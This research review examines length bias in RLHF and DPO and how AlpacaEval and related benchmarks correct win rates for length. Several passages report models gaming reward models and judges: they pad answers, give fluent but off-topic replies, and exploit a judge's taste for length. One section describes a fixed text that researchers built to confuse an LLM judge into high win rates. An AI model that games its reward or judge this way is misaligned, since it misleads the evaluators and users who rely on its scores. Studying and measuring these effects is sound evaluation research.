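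The printed examples from ordinary PPO include both real and superficial improvements. One WebGPT prompt is a multiple-choice question about which mixture a strong magnet will separate. The supervised model answered "paper cups and plastic cups". The PPO model correctly answered iron nails and aluminium nails, then discussed the other options in a long paragraph. A Stack prompt asks how to detect when the power cord is unplugged from a Symbian phone. The supervised model replied with little more than three links. The PPO model fluently explained how to do it on Android, which doesn't help the person asking but could easily look better than a list of links.

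Singhal and colleagues warn that AlpacaFarm's panel of model judges may be biased towards length. One of its three models is GPT-3.5, a version of which usually rated answers with padded lists as better in the MT-Bench test. Such a bias would raise the win rates of both kinds of PPO. It can't fully explain the results, because some of the longest answers did badly, but nobody checked them with human judges.

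### Length in the reward models

PPO lengthens answers because the reward model gives longer answers higher rewards. To measure this, Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers to each prompt and calculated the correlation between length and reward within each set. The correlation averaged 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD.

The preference data were much less lopsided than that. The preferred answer was the longer one in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs. To see how a slight imbalance could become a strong correlation, the team recorded how far the reward model scored the preferred answer above the rejected one in each training pair over several passes through the data.

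For most pairs the difference stayed close to zero, so the reward model had learned little from them. When it did pick an answer confidently, rightly or wrongly, it usually picked the longer one. Singhal and colleagues infer that a small number of easy pairs, in which longer is better, dominate the training. This pattern was clearest in the WebGPT reward model, which was also the least accurate. It chose the preferred answer in 61.5% of held-out pairs, compared with 70% for Stack and 80% for RLCD.

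Reward models built on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 were only slightly more accurate, so the problem did not seem to come from using a small model. DPO, which has no separate reward model, also lengthened answers on all three datasets. The problem does depend on what the preferences are about. A reward model fitted to harmlessness judgments had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, and PPO on it did not lengthen answers, which makes sense because refusals are short and usually harmless.

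Reward models have changed since then. *PIKA* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.31 between reward and answer length across 5,000 prompts with five candidate answers each. The highest-scoring candidate was the longest in 30.8% of cases, compared with 20% expected by chance. That correlation pools all the prompts, while the figures from Singhal and colleagues compare answers to the same prompt, so the drop from 0.72 to 0.31 does not cleanly measure progress. But the lower figure agrees with the finding by Fein and colleagues that several newer reward models no longer consistently favour long answers, and even penalise them in maths.

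### Attempts to remove the effect

If PPO could learn only length from these datasets, removing the effect of length should remove the gain. Singhal and colleagues tried several ways of removing it and compared each result with ordinary PPO. For reference, the supervised baseline won 42% of its comparisons with ordinary PPO on WebGPT and Stack, and 37% on RLCD.

Some of the changes were to PPO itself. Tripling the KL penalty brought WebGPT answers down to 120 tokens, but the model won only 43% to 45% of comparisons with ordinary PPO across the three datasets. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward stopped training from working at all on WebGPT and Stack. On RLCD it cut answers to 72 tokens and won 44%. Another option was to rescale each reward by a running mean and standard deviation:

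R′ = (R − μ)/σ

Rescaling does not explicitly target length, but it cut WebGPT answers from 230 tokens to 128, and the shorter answers still won 49% of comparisons with ordinary PPO. The extra 100 tokens evidently made almost no difference to these judges. However, rescaling lowered the win rate to 46% on Stack and 41% on RLCD.

Changing the preference data worked better on Stack. The team balanced the pairs by length, discarding some until the preferred answer was, for example, 20 tokens longer exactly as often as it was 20 tokens shorter. This lowered the reward model's correlation with length from 0.55 to −0.09. After PPO on the new reward model, answers averaged 148 tokens, shorter than the supervised baseline's 203, and beat ordinary PPO's answers 57% of the time. A different change to the data trained the reward model to score an answer to the right question above an answer to some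 other question. PPO on that reward model produced answers that were about as long as ordinary PPO's (256 tokens against 257) and beat them 58% of the time.

These two results are the strongest evidence in the paper against the idea that preference tuning only makes answers longer. One model won with much shorter answers and the other with answers of equal length. The first result would have been very unlikely if the judges strongly preferred longer answers.

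Neither change worked everywhere. Balancing the WebGPT data left a reward model that was right 52.6% of the time, barely above chance, which suggests that most of its accuracy had come from length. On RLCD the correlation stayed at 0.62 after balancing, and the resulting model won only 44% of comparisons against ordinary PPO. Stack may have been easier because upvotes reflect features a reward model can learn to recognise, such as working code, but the experiments don't establish this.

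Removing the reward for length can also do damage that a win rate might not show. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a modern reward model and subtracted a per-token penalty from the reward. As they raised the penalty, the average answer fell from 204 tokens to 170. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions that the model answers in its own words, fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. The same training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence at their original levels.

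Lamparth and colleagues argue that training pressure moved from length to confidence, another feature that reward models tend to favour, but confidence rose much less than accuracy fell. A model trained to be brief may also do worse on factual questions because it has less room to work out the answer. Under either explanation, correcting the length bias does not guarantee that the remaining gain reflects better quality. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for correcting such biases and found none that reported enough to rule out this kind of side effect.

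### Supervised tuning on the longest examples

Supervised tuning can also teach a model to give long answers, without any preference data. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tuned Llama-2-7B on only the 1,000 examples with the longest answers in Alpaca, a collection of 52,000 instructions with answers. They compared it with models tuned on other data, including one tuned on all of Alpaca and one tuned on LIMA, a set of 1,000 examples that its makers had carefully selected and written.

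With GPT-4 as the judge, the model trained on the longest examples beat the LIMA model in 46.3% of comparisons and lost in 28.3%; the rest were ties. The two models' answers were similar in length, so length can't explain much of that difference. LIMA's training answers were more than twice as long as the ones from Alpaca, so training on longer text did not necessarily lead to longer answers.

The full-Alpaca model wrote much shorter answers, so Zhao and colleagues tried to even out the lengths by preventing it from ending an answer before 150 tokens. The judges still preferred the model trained on long examples. That test is a little unfair, since a model that has finished its answer and cannot stop will probably write filler. In a better test, with Mistral-7B as the base model, they asked the full-Alpaca model for a certain number of paragraphs. Its answers then averaged 197 tokens, against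 184 for the long-example model, and it still lost. People also preferred the long-example model to the full-Alpaca model in 71% of 425 comparisons. They were told to ignore length, but may not have done so.

The table compares these models with preference-tuned ones on AlpacaEval 2.0. It gives win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, not corrected for length. All six models start from Llama-2-7B.

| Training | Preference examples | Win rate | Average length (characters) |
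|---|---|---|---|
| All of Alpaca | none | 2.74% | 586 |
| 1,000 longest | none | 3.16% | 1,810 |
| 1,000 longest, rewritten by GPT-3.5 | none | 6.00% | 1,732 |
| The same, with noise added in training | none | 7.88% | 1,801 |
| Llama-2-Chat (RLHF) | about 3 million | 4.96% | 1,479 |
| Tulu-2-DPO | 64,000 | 8.20% | 1,663 |

Tripling the length of answers raised the win rate by less than half a point. Rewriting the training answers almost doubled the win rate, with no increase in length. GPT-3.5 was prompted to find faults in an answer and then improve it, with suggestions such as adjusting the level of detail and adding bullet points. Some of the improvement could therefore come from formatting. Training on the rewritten answers did not reduce the model's knowledge. The model averaged 56.4% on a set of reasoning and factual tests, compared with 53.1% for Llama-2-7B before any tuning.

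The best of these supervised models came within a third of a point of the DPO model, so supervised tuning on better examples may achieve much of what preference tuning does on this benchmark. But preference tuning still influenced the supervised model indirectly. Text-davinci-003 wrote Alpaca's answers and GPT-3.5 wrote the rewrites, and OpenAI had trained both with human feedback. A model that imitates them picks up some of the style, and possibly some of the quality, that the feedback produced.

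### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the length-only experiment on a chat model from 2025 or 2026, with an ordinary reward model for comparison. Some papers use length alone in other ways. *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk* (2024) includes a baseline that picks the longest of 30 answers, without any training on length. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025), a baseline reward model fitted to the longest 10% of preference pairs did better than one fitted to a random 10%, but worse than one fitted to the pairs selected by the paper's own method. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) does the reverse, training a model to prefer the shorter of two answers regardless of correctness, and measures accuracy rather than a judge's opinion.

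In the most closely related study, *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models on maths problems with a reward that did not depend on whether the answers were correct. One part of the reward was for presenting the solution in a standard format. The other was for length, and by default it peaked at half the maximum length. The researchers scored the trained models by correctness, so a judge's taste could not affect the results.

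Averaged over three sets of competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 36.6%. Training on format alone raised this to 51.6%, and adding the length reward raised it to 56.8%. Training on the true answers gave 53.0%. The combined format and length reward ignored the content of the answers, but it improved accuracy at least as much as training on the true answers did. Xin and colleagues argue that such training makes a model use abilities it already has. As evidence, they report that before this training the model solved 94% of the problems in one of the sets at least once in 64 attempts.

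Qwen models are an unusual case, however. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes an experiment where even random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the same set by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little or got worse. One explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test, since it could complete over half of the problems when given the first 60% of the text. Xin and colleagues partly addressed this by using newer problems, on which the format-and-length reward again did slightly better than the reward based on true answers (18.8% against 16.3%). On a Llama model with extra maths training, the format-and-length reward raised the score by 17 points and the true-answer reward raised it by 20. The length part accounted for about 5 of those 17 points.

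This makes a real improvement from length-only PPO more believable. Perhaps Llama-7B could already write fuller and better answers than it usually did, and rewarding a target length was enough to make it do so. But these experiments were on maths rather than open-ended chat, and most of their gain came from format, which the length-only chat experiment did not reward.

Evidence from a recent chat model suggests that preference tuning can still work without making answers longer. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning doubled Qwen3-8B's average response length from 1,171 tokens to 2,343 on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of difficult user requests. A version that scales the reward according to length raised the model's score from 77.2 to 92.8, while its responses averaged 1,178 tokens.

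*Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* reports a similar result with a different method. In this kind of training, the model writes several answers to a prompt, and those that score above the group's average become more likely. The method uses only the reward model's scores to determine which answers those are, then reinforces the shorter ones among them more strongly. For Qwen3-4B, ordinary training raised the average score on three benchmarks from 20.5 to 32.0, and the length-aware method raised it to 32.3 with responses about a third shorter. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the score rose from 43.0 to 60.3 with ordinary training and to 60.0 with the length-aware method. Both models' final responses were also shorter than they had been before training.

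These gains did not depend on producing more tokens. However, they are not direct evidence about gains over a supervised baseline, because both starting models had already been through a developer's full training. The improvement was also limited to dialogue and creative writing. On IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, ordinary training lowered both models' scores (from 29.2 to 26.9 and from 53.0 to 40.1), and the length-aware method did not restore them.

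The token counts in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* include the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, so a one-third cut in total tokens doesn't show how much shorter the answers themselves became. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report on an Nvidia model, found that responses grew quickly during RLHF and that most of the growth was in this reasoning, which the reward model never scored. A judge's preference for long answers cannot explain growth in text that the judge isn't given.

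## Correcting win rates for length by regression

Researchers can also adjust for length without training a model or rewriting an answer. Using votes that judges have already cast, they fit an equation that predicts each vote from the identities of the two models and the lengths of their answers. Then they use it to predict the vote if both answers were the same length. This method takes few resources and works on almost any collection of votes, but it can't distinguish padding from a useful extra step.

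### An early correction for summaries

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) made this correction in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, two years before InstructGPT. The OpenAI team trained models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. Labelers preferred the summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to the posters' own summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times that size.

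The feedback models wrote longer summaries than the posts' authors did, because labelers tended to like longer ones within the token limit. To allow for this, the team fitted a logistic regression, which amounts to a Bradley-Terry model with an extra term for length:

P(A beats B) = σ( a_A − a_B + c · log(len_A / len_B) )

Here a_A and a_B are the strengths of the two summaries' sources, len_A and len_B are the summaries' lengths, and c is the estimated effect of relative length. When the lengths are equal, the logarithm of their ratio is zero, so the length term drops out. The remaining prediction is the length-controlled preference.

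Controlling for length lowered the feedback models' win rates against the human-written reference summaries by about 5 percentage points, but the 6.7-billion-parameter model still won about 65% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues estimate that length explains about a third of the gap between feedback and supervised training at that size. They also found that the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model beat its supervised counterpart at every summary length, which is reassuring because that comparison doesn't depend on choosing the right regression equation.

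The third that length explains may reflect useful content rather than padding. Labelers also rated the summaries' coverage, accuracy and coherence, and the feedback models improved most on coverage, which takes more words. In one example, a 20-year-old man asks for tips about a date at the beach. The supervised model's 25-word summary leaves out that this is his first ever date. The feedback model's 28-word summary includes that detail but also ends with a needless "Thanks!", and the regression treats both additions alike.

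The reward model had a length bias of its own. The team asked labelers to improve existing summaries with small edits, then checked how often the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model and other people preferred the edited version. When the edit made the summary shorter, the reward model preferred it 62.6% of the time and people 76.4%. (An appendix table gives slightly different figures, 66.0% and 76.2%.) When the edit made it longer, the rates were almost equal, at 89.2% and 88.6%. Training on this reward model could therefore have made the summaries longer than the labelers wanted.

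### Asking labelers to allow for length

A year later, some of the same researchers tried to account for length in their instructions to labelers. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained models to summarise novels piece by piece and asked labelers to judge each summary against its own length budget. If one summary had a budget of 100 tokens and the other 200, the labelers were to say which had made better use of its budget.

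The team found that length then had an insignificant effect on rated quality, so they did not correct for it afterwards. The 175-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons still clearly beat its supervised baseline at summarising whole books, although the improvement was smaller for 6-billion-parameter models.

That comparison somewhat favors the preference-tuned models, which had more training data, so the team ran a more careful test on short passages with a 6-billion-parameter model. A model trained on 5,000 example summaries and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as one trained on 10,000 example summaries. A model trained on 10,000 of each did significantly better than one trained on 20,000 example summaries. Comparisons also took labelers about a third as long to produce. Preference tuning therefore had a real advantage here, at least with enough data, and that advantage is hard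 to attribute to length.

A budget lets labelers judge whether the extra text was worth having, which a regression can't do. But it only works if labelers follow the instruction, and the votes have to be collected under that instruction from the start.

### The AlpacaEval regression

The best-known length correction is the one that Dubois and colleagues built for AlpacaEval. Its baseline is GPT-4 Turbo, which answers the same prompts as every model on the leaderboard. For each model they fit

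P(judge prefers m) = σ( θ_m − θ_b + φ · tanh( (len(z_m) − len(z_b)) / s ) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x )

The terms inside the brackets add up to the log-odds that the judge prefers the evaluated model m to the baseline b:

- θ_m − θ_b is the general difference in strength between the two models.
- The term with φ is the effect of length. The length difference is divided by s, its standard deviation across prompts, and then passed through tanh, a curve that rises steeply at first and levels off at 1. A difference of one standard deviation gives 0.76, two give 0.96, and three give 0.995. Beyond a certain point, extra length barely matters.
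- γ_x is the difficulty of prompt x for the baseline, and ψ_m − ψ_b is how strongly that difficulty affects this pair of models. It allows for the baseline being much better at, say, coding than at other tasks.

The length-controlled win rate leaves out the length term and averages over the prompts:

LC win rate = 100 · E_x[ σ( θ_m − θ_b + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x ) ]

Suppose that for one prompt the strength term is 0.40 and the difficulty term is −0.15. The model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and φ is 0.79, so the length term is 0.79 × 0.76 = 0.60. The total is 0.85, which gives a 70% chance of winning. Without the length term, the total is 0.25, which gives a 56% chance.

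Removing the same length term changes the win rate less when one model is far ahead. If the total had been 3.0, removing 0.60 would have lowered the chance of winning from 95% to 92%. The same drop in percentage points therefore reflects a larger length term for a strong model than for one near 50%.

The correction can also raise a score. GPT-4 Turbo's answers average 2,049 characters, and most models write shorter ones. If the judge prefers longer answers, the length term for these models is usually negative, so removing it raises their scores. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 averages 1,140 characters, and the correction raised its score from 15.8% to 30.2%.

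Dubois and colleagues estimate the difficulties γ_x once, from all the models together, and then fit the other terms for each model separately, so adding a new model doesn't change the existing scores. The corrected number also has the symmetry of a win rate. A model gets 50% against itself, and if m scores 60% against b, then b scores 40% against m.

### How well it works

To see whether models could still gain by being wordy, Dubois and colleagues asked several of them to answer normally, as concisely as possible, or with as much detail as possible. The table gives some of the win rates against GPT-4 Turbo's normal answers.

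| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: controlled | Normal: raw | Normal: controlled | Detailed: raw | Detailed: controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 64.3% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 21.6% | 15.8% | 30.2% | 23.2% | 33.8% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 23.0% | 18.3% | 23.7% | 24.6% | 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 18.2% | 15.7% | 25.3% | 24.4% | 30.3% |

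The correction works very well for Mixtral and fairly well for GPT-4 Turbo. For the other two models, asking for detail instead of concision still adds about 12 points, compared with 14 or 15 before the correction. Dubois and colleagues report that the normalised standard deviation across the three prompts falls from 25% to 10%, but part of that fall comes from dividing by higher average scores. The June 2023 GPT-4's range shrinks from about 1.07 to 0.62 in log-odds, the scale the regression uses. Some of the remaining difference may be deserved, since a model told to be concise can leave out things the reader needed.

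The other main test compares AlpacaEval's ranking with Chatbot Arena's. Across 38 models, the correction raised the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98, an improvement that is suggestive but not conclusive (p = 0.07). Arena voters may also prefer long answers, so a ranking could match theirs closely and still be biased toward length. The improvement may only mean that GPT-4 Turbo's judgments favored long answers more than the voters' did.

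Correcting for length lowered the win rates of some open preference-tuned models on the leaderboard. A Mistral model trained with DPO and set to pick the best of 16 answers fell from 34.9% to 30.0%, and its answers averaged 2,616 characters. Dubois and colleagues say that the largest falls in rank were among open models trained with RLHF, which fits the idea that their developers had exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers.

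Such a drop also depends on the baseline, so *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* is misleading when it treats the drop as a measure of how much a model's score depended on length. If a supervised model averages 600 characters and its preference-tuned version averages 1,800, both write less than GPT-4 Turbo, so the correction would probably raise both scores, even if length explained the whole difference between them. The relevant test for preference tuning is whether the correction shrinks the gap between the two models.

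Dubois and colleagues also tried to cheat their own metric. They cut GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The short answers nearly always lost, so the regression attributed the losses to length and predicted a high win rate at equal length. Controlling for length therefore raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Adding a regularisation penalty on large values of φ reduced the controlled rate to 12.2% and barely changed the scores of models whose answers hadn't been manipulated.

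They compared their method with two simpler ones. The length-balanced win rate, like the 55% in the household-repairs example, averages the model's win rate on prompts where its answer is longer with its win rate on prompts where its answer is shorter. The length-normalised win rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average length difference.

| Metric | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Variation across verbosity prompts | Points gained by truncation |
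|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Length-normalised | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

Balancing is fragile because one of the two groups can be tiny. If a model almost always writes longer answers than the baseline, its few shorter answers count for half its score. Normalising works surprisingly well, and truncating answers affects it less than it affects the regression, but the result is no longer a win rate.

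### Whether to adjust away informative length

The most serious objection is that longer answers often contain more of the information people want. Hu and colleagues asked 25 researchers and technology professionals to compare models' answers with AlpacaEval's usual GPT-4 Turbo answers. They preferred GPT-4's concise answers 10.8% of the time and its detailed ones 61.6% of the time. The raw win rates, 16.0% and 65.8%, were closer to these votes than the length-controlled rates, 35.2% and 54.1%. Hu and colleagues conclude that the length-controlled metric is misaligned with human preferences.

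That comparison isn't entirely fair, because the controlled win rate is supposed to exclude the effect of length, while the human votes still include it. A better comparison uses the team's own benchmark, AdapAlpaca, which matches lengths directly. GPT-4 Turbo wrote five sets of reference answers, from 0–200 words up to 800–1,000 words, and the benchmark compares each tested answer with a reference from the same length range. The team also collected human votes on these pairs.

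| Answers | Human votes, usual reference | Length-controlled win rate | Human votes, matched reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, concise | 10.8% | 35.2% | 29.6% |
| GPT-4, detailed | 61.6% | 54.1% | 56.0% |
| GPT-4, quality prompt | 66.7% | 49.4% | 58.9% |
| Llama 3 70B, concise | 5.7% | 25.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama 3 70B, detailed | 46.1% | 38.6% | 42.0% |
| Llama 3 70B, quality prompt | 53.5% | 42.6% | 51.6% |

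The "quality prompt" asks for an answer that is relevant and logical as well as detailed. The regression's corrected win rates are within four points of the matched human votes for detailed answers, about nine points too low for both models' quality-prompt answers, and far too high for Llama's concise answers. For GPT-4, the regression ranks the detailed answers above the quality-prompt ones, but people preferred the quality-prompt answers with either reference. The regression therefore has a problem, though a smaller one than Hu and colleagues suggest.

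Matching has weaknesses too. The ranges are 200 words wide, and the references in the shortest range average 146 words, so a 40-word answer can still be compared with a reference several times its length. Matching also measures something slightly different. AdapAlpaca compares short answers with short references, whereas the regression makes a single prediction for equal length, whether both answers are short or both are long. A model might be good at short answers and bad at long ones, or the reverse.

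Hu and colleagues defend length that adds information, but their benchmark also removes most of its advantage because it compares a detailed answer with one of equal length. They agree with Dubois and colleagues that a metric should not reward length itself, but disagree about how to remove its effect. When reference answers were matched for length, DPO still improved the Tülu 2 models they tested, though by somewhat less than without matching.

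There is a good practical argument for adjusting for length even when the extra text is useful. Adding one instruction to write longer answers raised GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate from 50% to 64.3% without any training, so a developer measuring what preference tuning achieved should not count a gain that a prompt could have delivered. This argument assumes that the supervised model could write a good long answer if asked. If it would only ramble, then the model learned to use the extra length well through preference tuning, and the correction hides part of that gain. Most users also never ask for more detail, so a model's default length affects how useful it is to them.

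More information isn't always better, either. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested model judges on answers about images. The more informative answer was misleading in 32% of the original pairs, and the judges were right more than 65% of the time. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, accuracy fell to slightly above chance. The judges apparently rewarded information without checking it against the image. A text judge that did the same would favour detailed wrong answers, so its vote for a longer answer could be wrong even when the extra length adds information.

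The drop in a model's lead after length correction probably overstates how much length biased the judge, because the correction also removes credit for some content that deserved to win. The drop is a better estimate of how much of the lead was associated with length, whatever the reason.

Evaluators can avoid the dispute by stating the desired length in the prompt. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) argues that many requests don't define the right length, and that a stated limit removes this ambiguity. The paper also shows that AlpacaEval's correction is incomplete, since changing only the length instructions moved one DPO-trained Llama 3 model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29%. Like the budgets for book summaries, a stated limit requires new answers and new votes.

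### Estimates that depend on the slope

A regression estimates how much difference each extra word makes, and that estimate can determine the result. Stiennon and colleagues also tested their Reddit-trained models on news articles, where labelers rated summary quality from 1 to 7. The 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model averaged 4.41, with summaries averaging 127 characters. The model trained on human feedback averaged 5.25, a lead of 0.84 points, with summaries averaging 175 characters.

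The team also estimated that each additional 100 characters raised the feedback model's rating by 0.87 points and the supervised model's by 0.38. At these rates, shortening the feedback model's summaries by 48 characters would lower their rating by 0.42 points, so length would explain half of the lead. Lengthening the supervised model's summaries by 48 characters would raise their rating by only 0.18 points, so length would explain about a fifth. Both calculations use the same data and compare the models at equal length, and neither is obviously wrong.

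Predictions become less reliable as the lengths get further apart. T5, a model trained on news summaries, had an average score of 5.92 with summaries of 316 characters. Extending the feedback model's regression line to that length gives 6.48, well above T5's score. But 316 characters is almost five standard deviations above the feedback model's average length, so it had written almost no summaries that long, and its line would probably have flattened well before that length. Stiennon and colleagues say only that the feedback model would probably do better with longer summaries.

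AlpacaEval has the same weakness. Each model has its own φ, which the regression estimates from the prompts where that model wrote more or less than the baseline. If a model writes far more on nearly every prompt, tanh is close to 1 throughout and the length term is almost constant. The regression then can't separate the effect of the model's quality from the effect of its length, and the split between them depends largely on the regularisation.

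This may explain an odd result in Hu and colleagues' data. They scored GPT-4 Turbo's reference answers from each length range against its usual answers, which average 364 words. Answers of about 700 words had a raw win rate of 71.2% and a length-controlled win rate of 54.3%. At about 900 words, the raw rate fell only to 67.0%, but the controlled rate fell to 36.2%. The longest answers may have been worse, but it is hard to believe they were that much worse.

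It is sensible to check how often the two models write answers of similar length before trusting the correction. If they rarely do, the controlled win rate is mostly a guess about answers that neither model wrote.

### Formatting and deliberate cheating

A win rate corrected for length still reflects other features of style. In *RSI Arena* (2026), which ranks models by people's votes, the estimated effects of list items (0.29) and bold text (0.22) were both larger than that of length (0.17), while headers had no effect. A model that learned to use more bold text would keep most of the advantage it gained from doing so after a correction for length alone. The correction does remove some of the effect of lists, because they tend to make answers longer.

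Dubois and colleagues point out that the same regression can include other features as extra terms, as public leaderboards with style control do. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) instead holds length fixed to measure how much another feature of an answer changes the judge's vote. But analysts can only adjust for features that someone has thought to measure, and confident tone is harder to measure than bold text.

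A model can also win without answering the prompt at all. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted the same text as the answer to every AlpacaEval prompt, written to confuse the judge about what it was comparing. It got a raw win rate of 76.9% and a length-controlled one of 86.5%, when the best verified model on the leaderboard had 57.5%. Texts that used only self-praise won less than 1% of the time.

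The fixed text's high win rate is mainly a failure of the judge, since a person would reject the text at once, and it is little evidence about models that don't try to game the judge. But the length correction made the failure worse. It added almost 10 points to the win rate because the text was short, and for the same reason it raised an earlier version's win rate by 17 points, from 59.5% to 76.8%.

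### Use and criticism in 2026

Researchers still use the metric, usually alongside the raw win rate. *SP^2DPO* (2026), which proposes a variant of DPO, reports both. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* compares its length-aware training with ordinary reinforcement learning, using a similar correction built into Arena-Hard-v2. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced much longer responses. After the correction, the length-aware model scored 17.3 on hard prompts and 48.3 on creative writing, compared with 16.6 and 46.2 for the ordinary one. The margins of error overlap in both cases, so the extra length brought no measurable advantage.

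The method has also spread beyond chat. *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) found that length-controlled and raw win rates differed by only one or two points, which is unsurprising because the source text largely determines how long a translation should be. According to the paper, the method needs at least about 400 items per comparison, which rules it out for many small tests.

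*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) points out that the length correction changes the overall win rate but none of the individual verdicts, so it can't help when a judge gives different verdicts on the same pair. In one near-tie between two Llama models, a Gemini judge reversed the ranking in 4 of 10 repeat runs. Differences of a point or two between corrected scores may be noise of this kind.

Fein and colleagues object that AlpacaEval's correction estimates one length effect per model, although an essay prompt calls for a much longer answer than a question about a date. They found a related problem when correcting reward models for length. A method that applied one adjustment across all prompts removed the overall correlation between length and reward, but left an average correlation of 0.116 among answers to the same prompt. Their own method, which edits the reward model's internal activations,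 reduced this to 0.035. For some prompts, the single adjustment overcorrected, so a reward model might favour an answer for being too short.

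## Supervised and preference-tuned models compared at equal length

The most direct test is to preference-tune a supervised model and then compare the two models on answers of about the same length. Few studies run exactly this test, but papers proposing new training methods often report most of the data it needs, including scores for the supervised and tuned models and either a length correction or average answer lengths. In most of these papers, a large gain remains after allowing for length.

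### Scores before and after preference tuning

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, compared nine preference-tuning methods from the same starting points. They first trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on a dialogue dataset, UltraChat, to get supervised models, and then preference-tuned those on UltraFeedback. Their own method, SimPO, is a variant of DPO that drops the reference model and scores an answer by its average log-probability per token:

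r(x, y) = (β/|y|) · log π(y|x)

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the answer. Training minimises the average of

−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) − γ )

where γ is a positive margin by which the preferred answer should come out ahead. The division by |y| matters because a long answer has a lower total log-probability than a short one. If the preferred answer is the longer of the two, training on totals has to inflate the probabilities of its tokens to put it ahead. When Meng and colleagues left the division out, the model wrote longer and worse answers.

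In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) retested the supervised Llama-3 model and most of the tuned models from that project, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They also added their own method, AttentionPO. It prompts the starting model to choose the better of two answers, measures the model's attention to each answer token as it gives its verdict, and gives tokens with more attention more weight in the DPO loss.

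The table shows AlpacaEval win rates against GPT-4 Turbo before and after preference tuning.

| Starting model | Method | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, supervised | DPO | 6.2% → 12.5% | 8.4% → 15.1% | Meng and colleagues |
| Mistral-7B, supervised | SimPO | 6.2% → 20.8% | 8.4% → 21.5% | Meng and colleagues |
| Mistral-7B, supervised | DPO | 4.2% → 14.6% | 8.8% → 18.6% | Huang and colleagues |
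| Llama-3-8B, supervised | DPO | 4.6% → 17.7% | 9.2% → 22.9% | Huang and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B, supervised | SimPO | 4.6% → 29.1% | 9.2% → 32.3% | Huang and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | DPO | 25.3% → 37.9% | 26.0% → 40.3% | Meng and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | DPO | 32.6% → 44.7% | 33.6% → 49.0% | Huang and colleagues |

The last two rows are a slightly different comparison. Llama-3-8B-Instruct is Meta's finished chat model, and Meng and colleagues point out that it may already have been through RLHF, so these rows show what a further round of preference tuning adds. Longer answers don't explain that gain, because the average answer in Meng and colleagues' test shrank from 1,899 characters to 1,837.

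Preference tuning's gains over the supervised models look about as large with length control as without it. DPO added 13.1 points to the supervised Llama-3 model's raw win rate and 13.7 points to its length-controlled win rate. These similar gains do not show that length explains none of the improvement.

### Two scores against a third model

AlpacaEval compares both models with GPT-4 Turbo, not with each other, so subtracting one length-controlled score from the other does not give the length-controlled win rate between them. Percentage points are also misleading at scores this low, because going from 5% to 10% more than doubles a model's odds of winning.

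If the Bradley-Terry model holds, GPT-4 Turbo's strength cancels out, and one can estimate the missing win rate from the two published ones:

P(t beats s) ≈ σ( ln[p_t/(1 − p_t)] − ln[p_s/(1 − p_s)] )

Here p_t and p_s are the tuned and supervised models' win rates against the same opponent. For the supervised Llama-3 model and its DPO version, the raw scores imply that DPO would win about 82% of direct comparisons, and the length-controlled scores imply about 75%. Length therefore seems to explain part of the lead, even though the gap in points grew slightly after the correction.

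This estimate is rough. GPT-4 Turbo beats both models on most prompts, and a prompt on which both lose is weak evidence of which is better. The correction also estimates a separate length effect for each model, and it defines "equal length" as the length of GPT-4 Turbo's answer, which may be much longer than either model usually writes.

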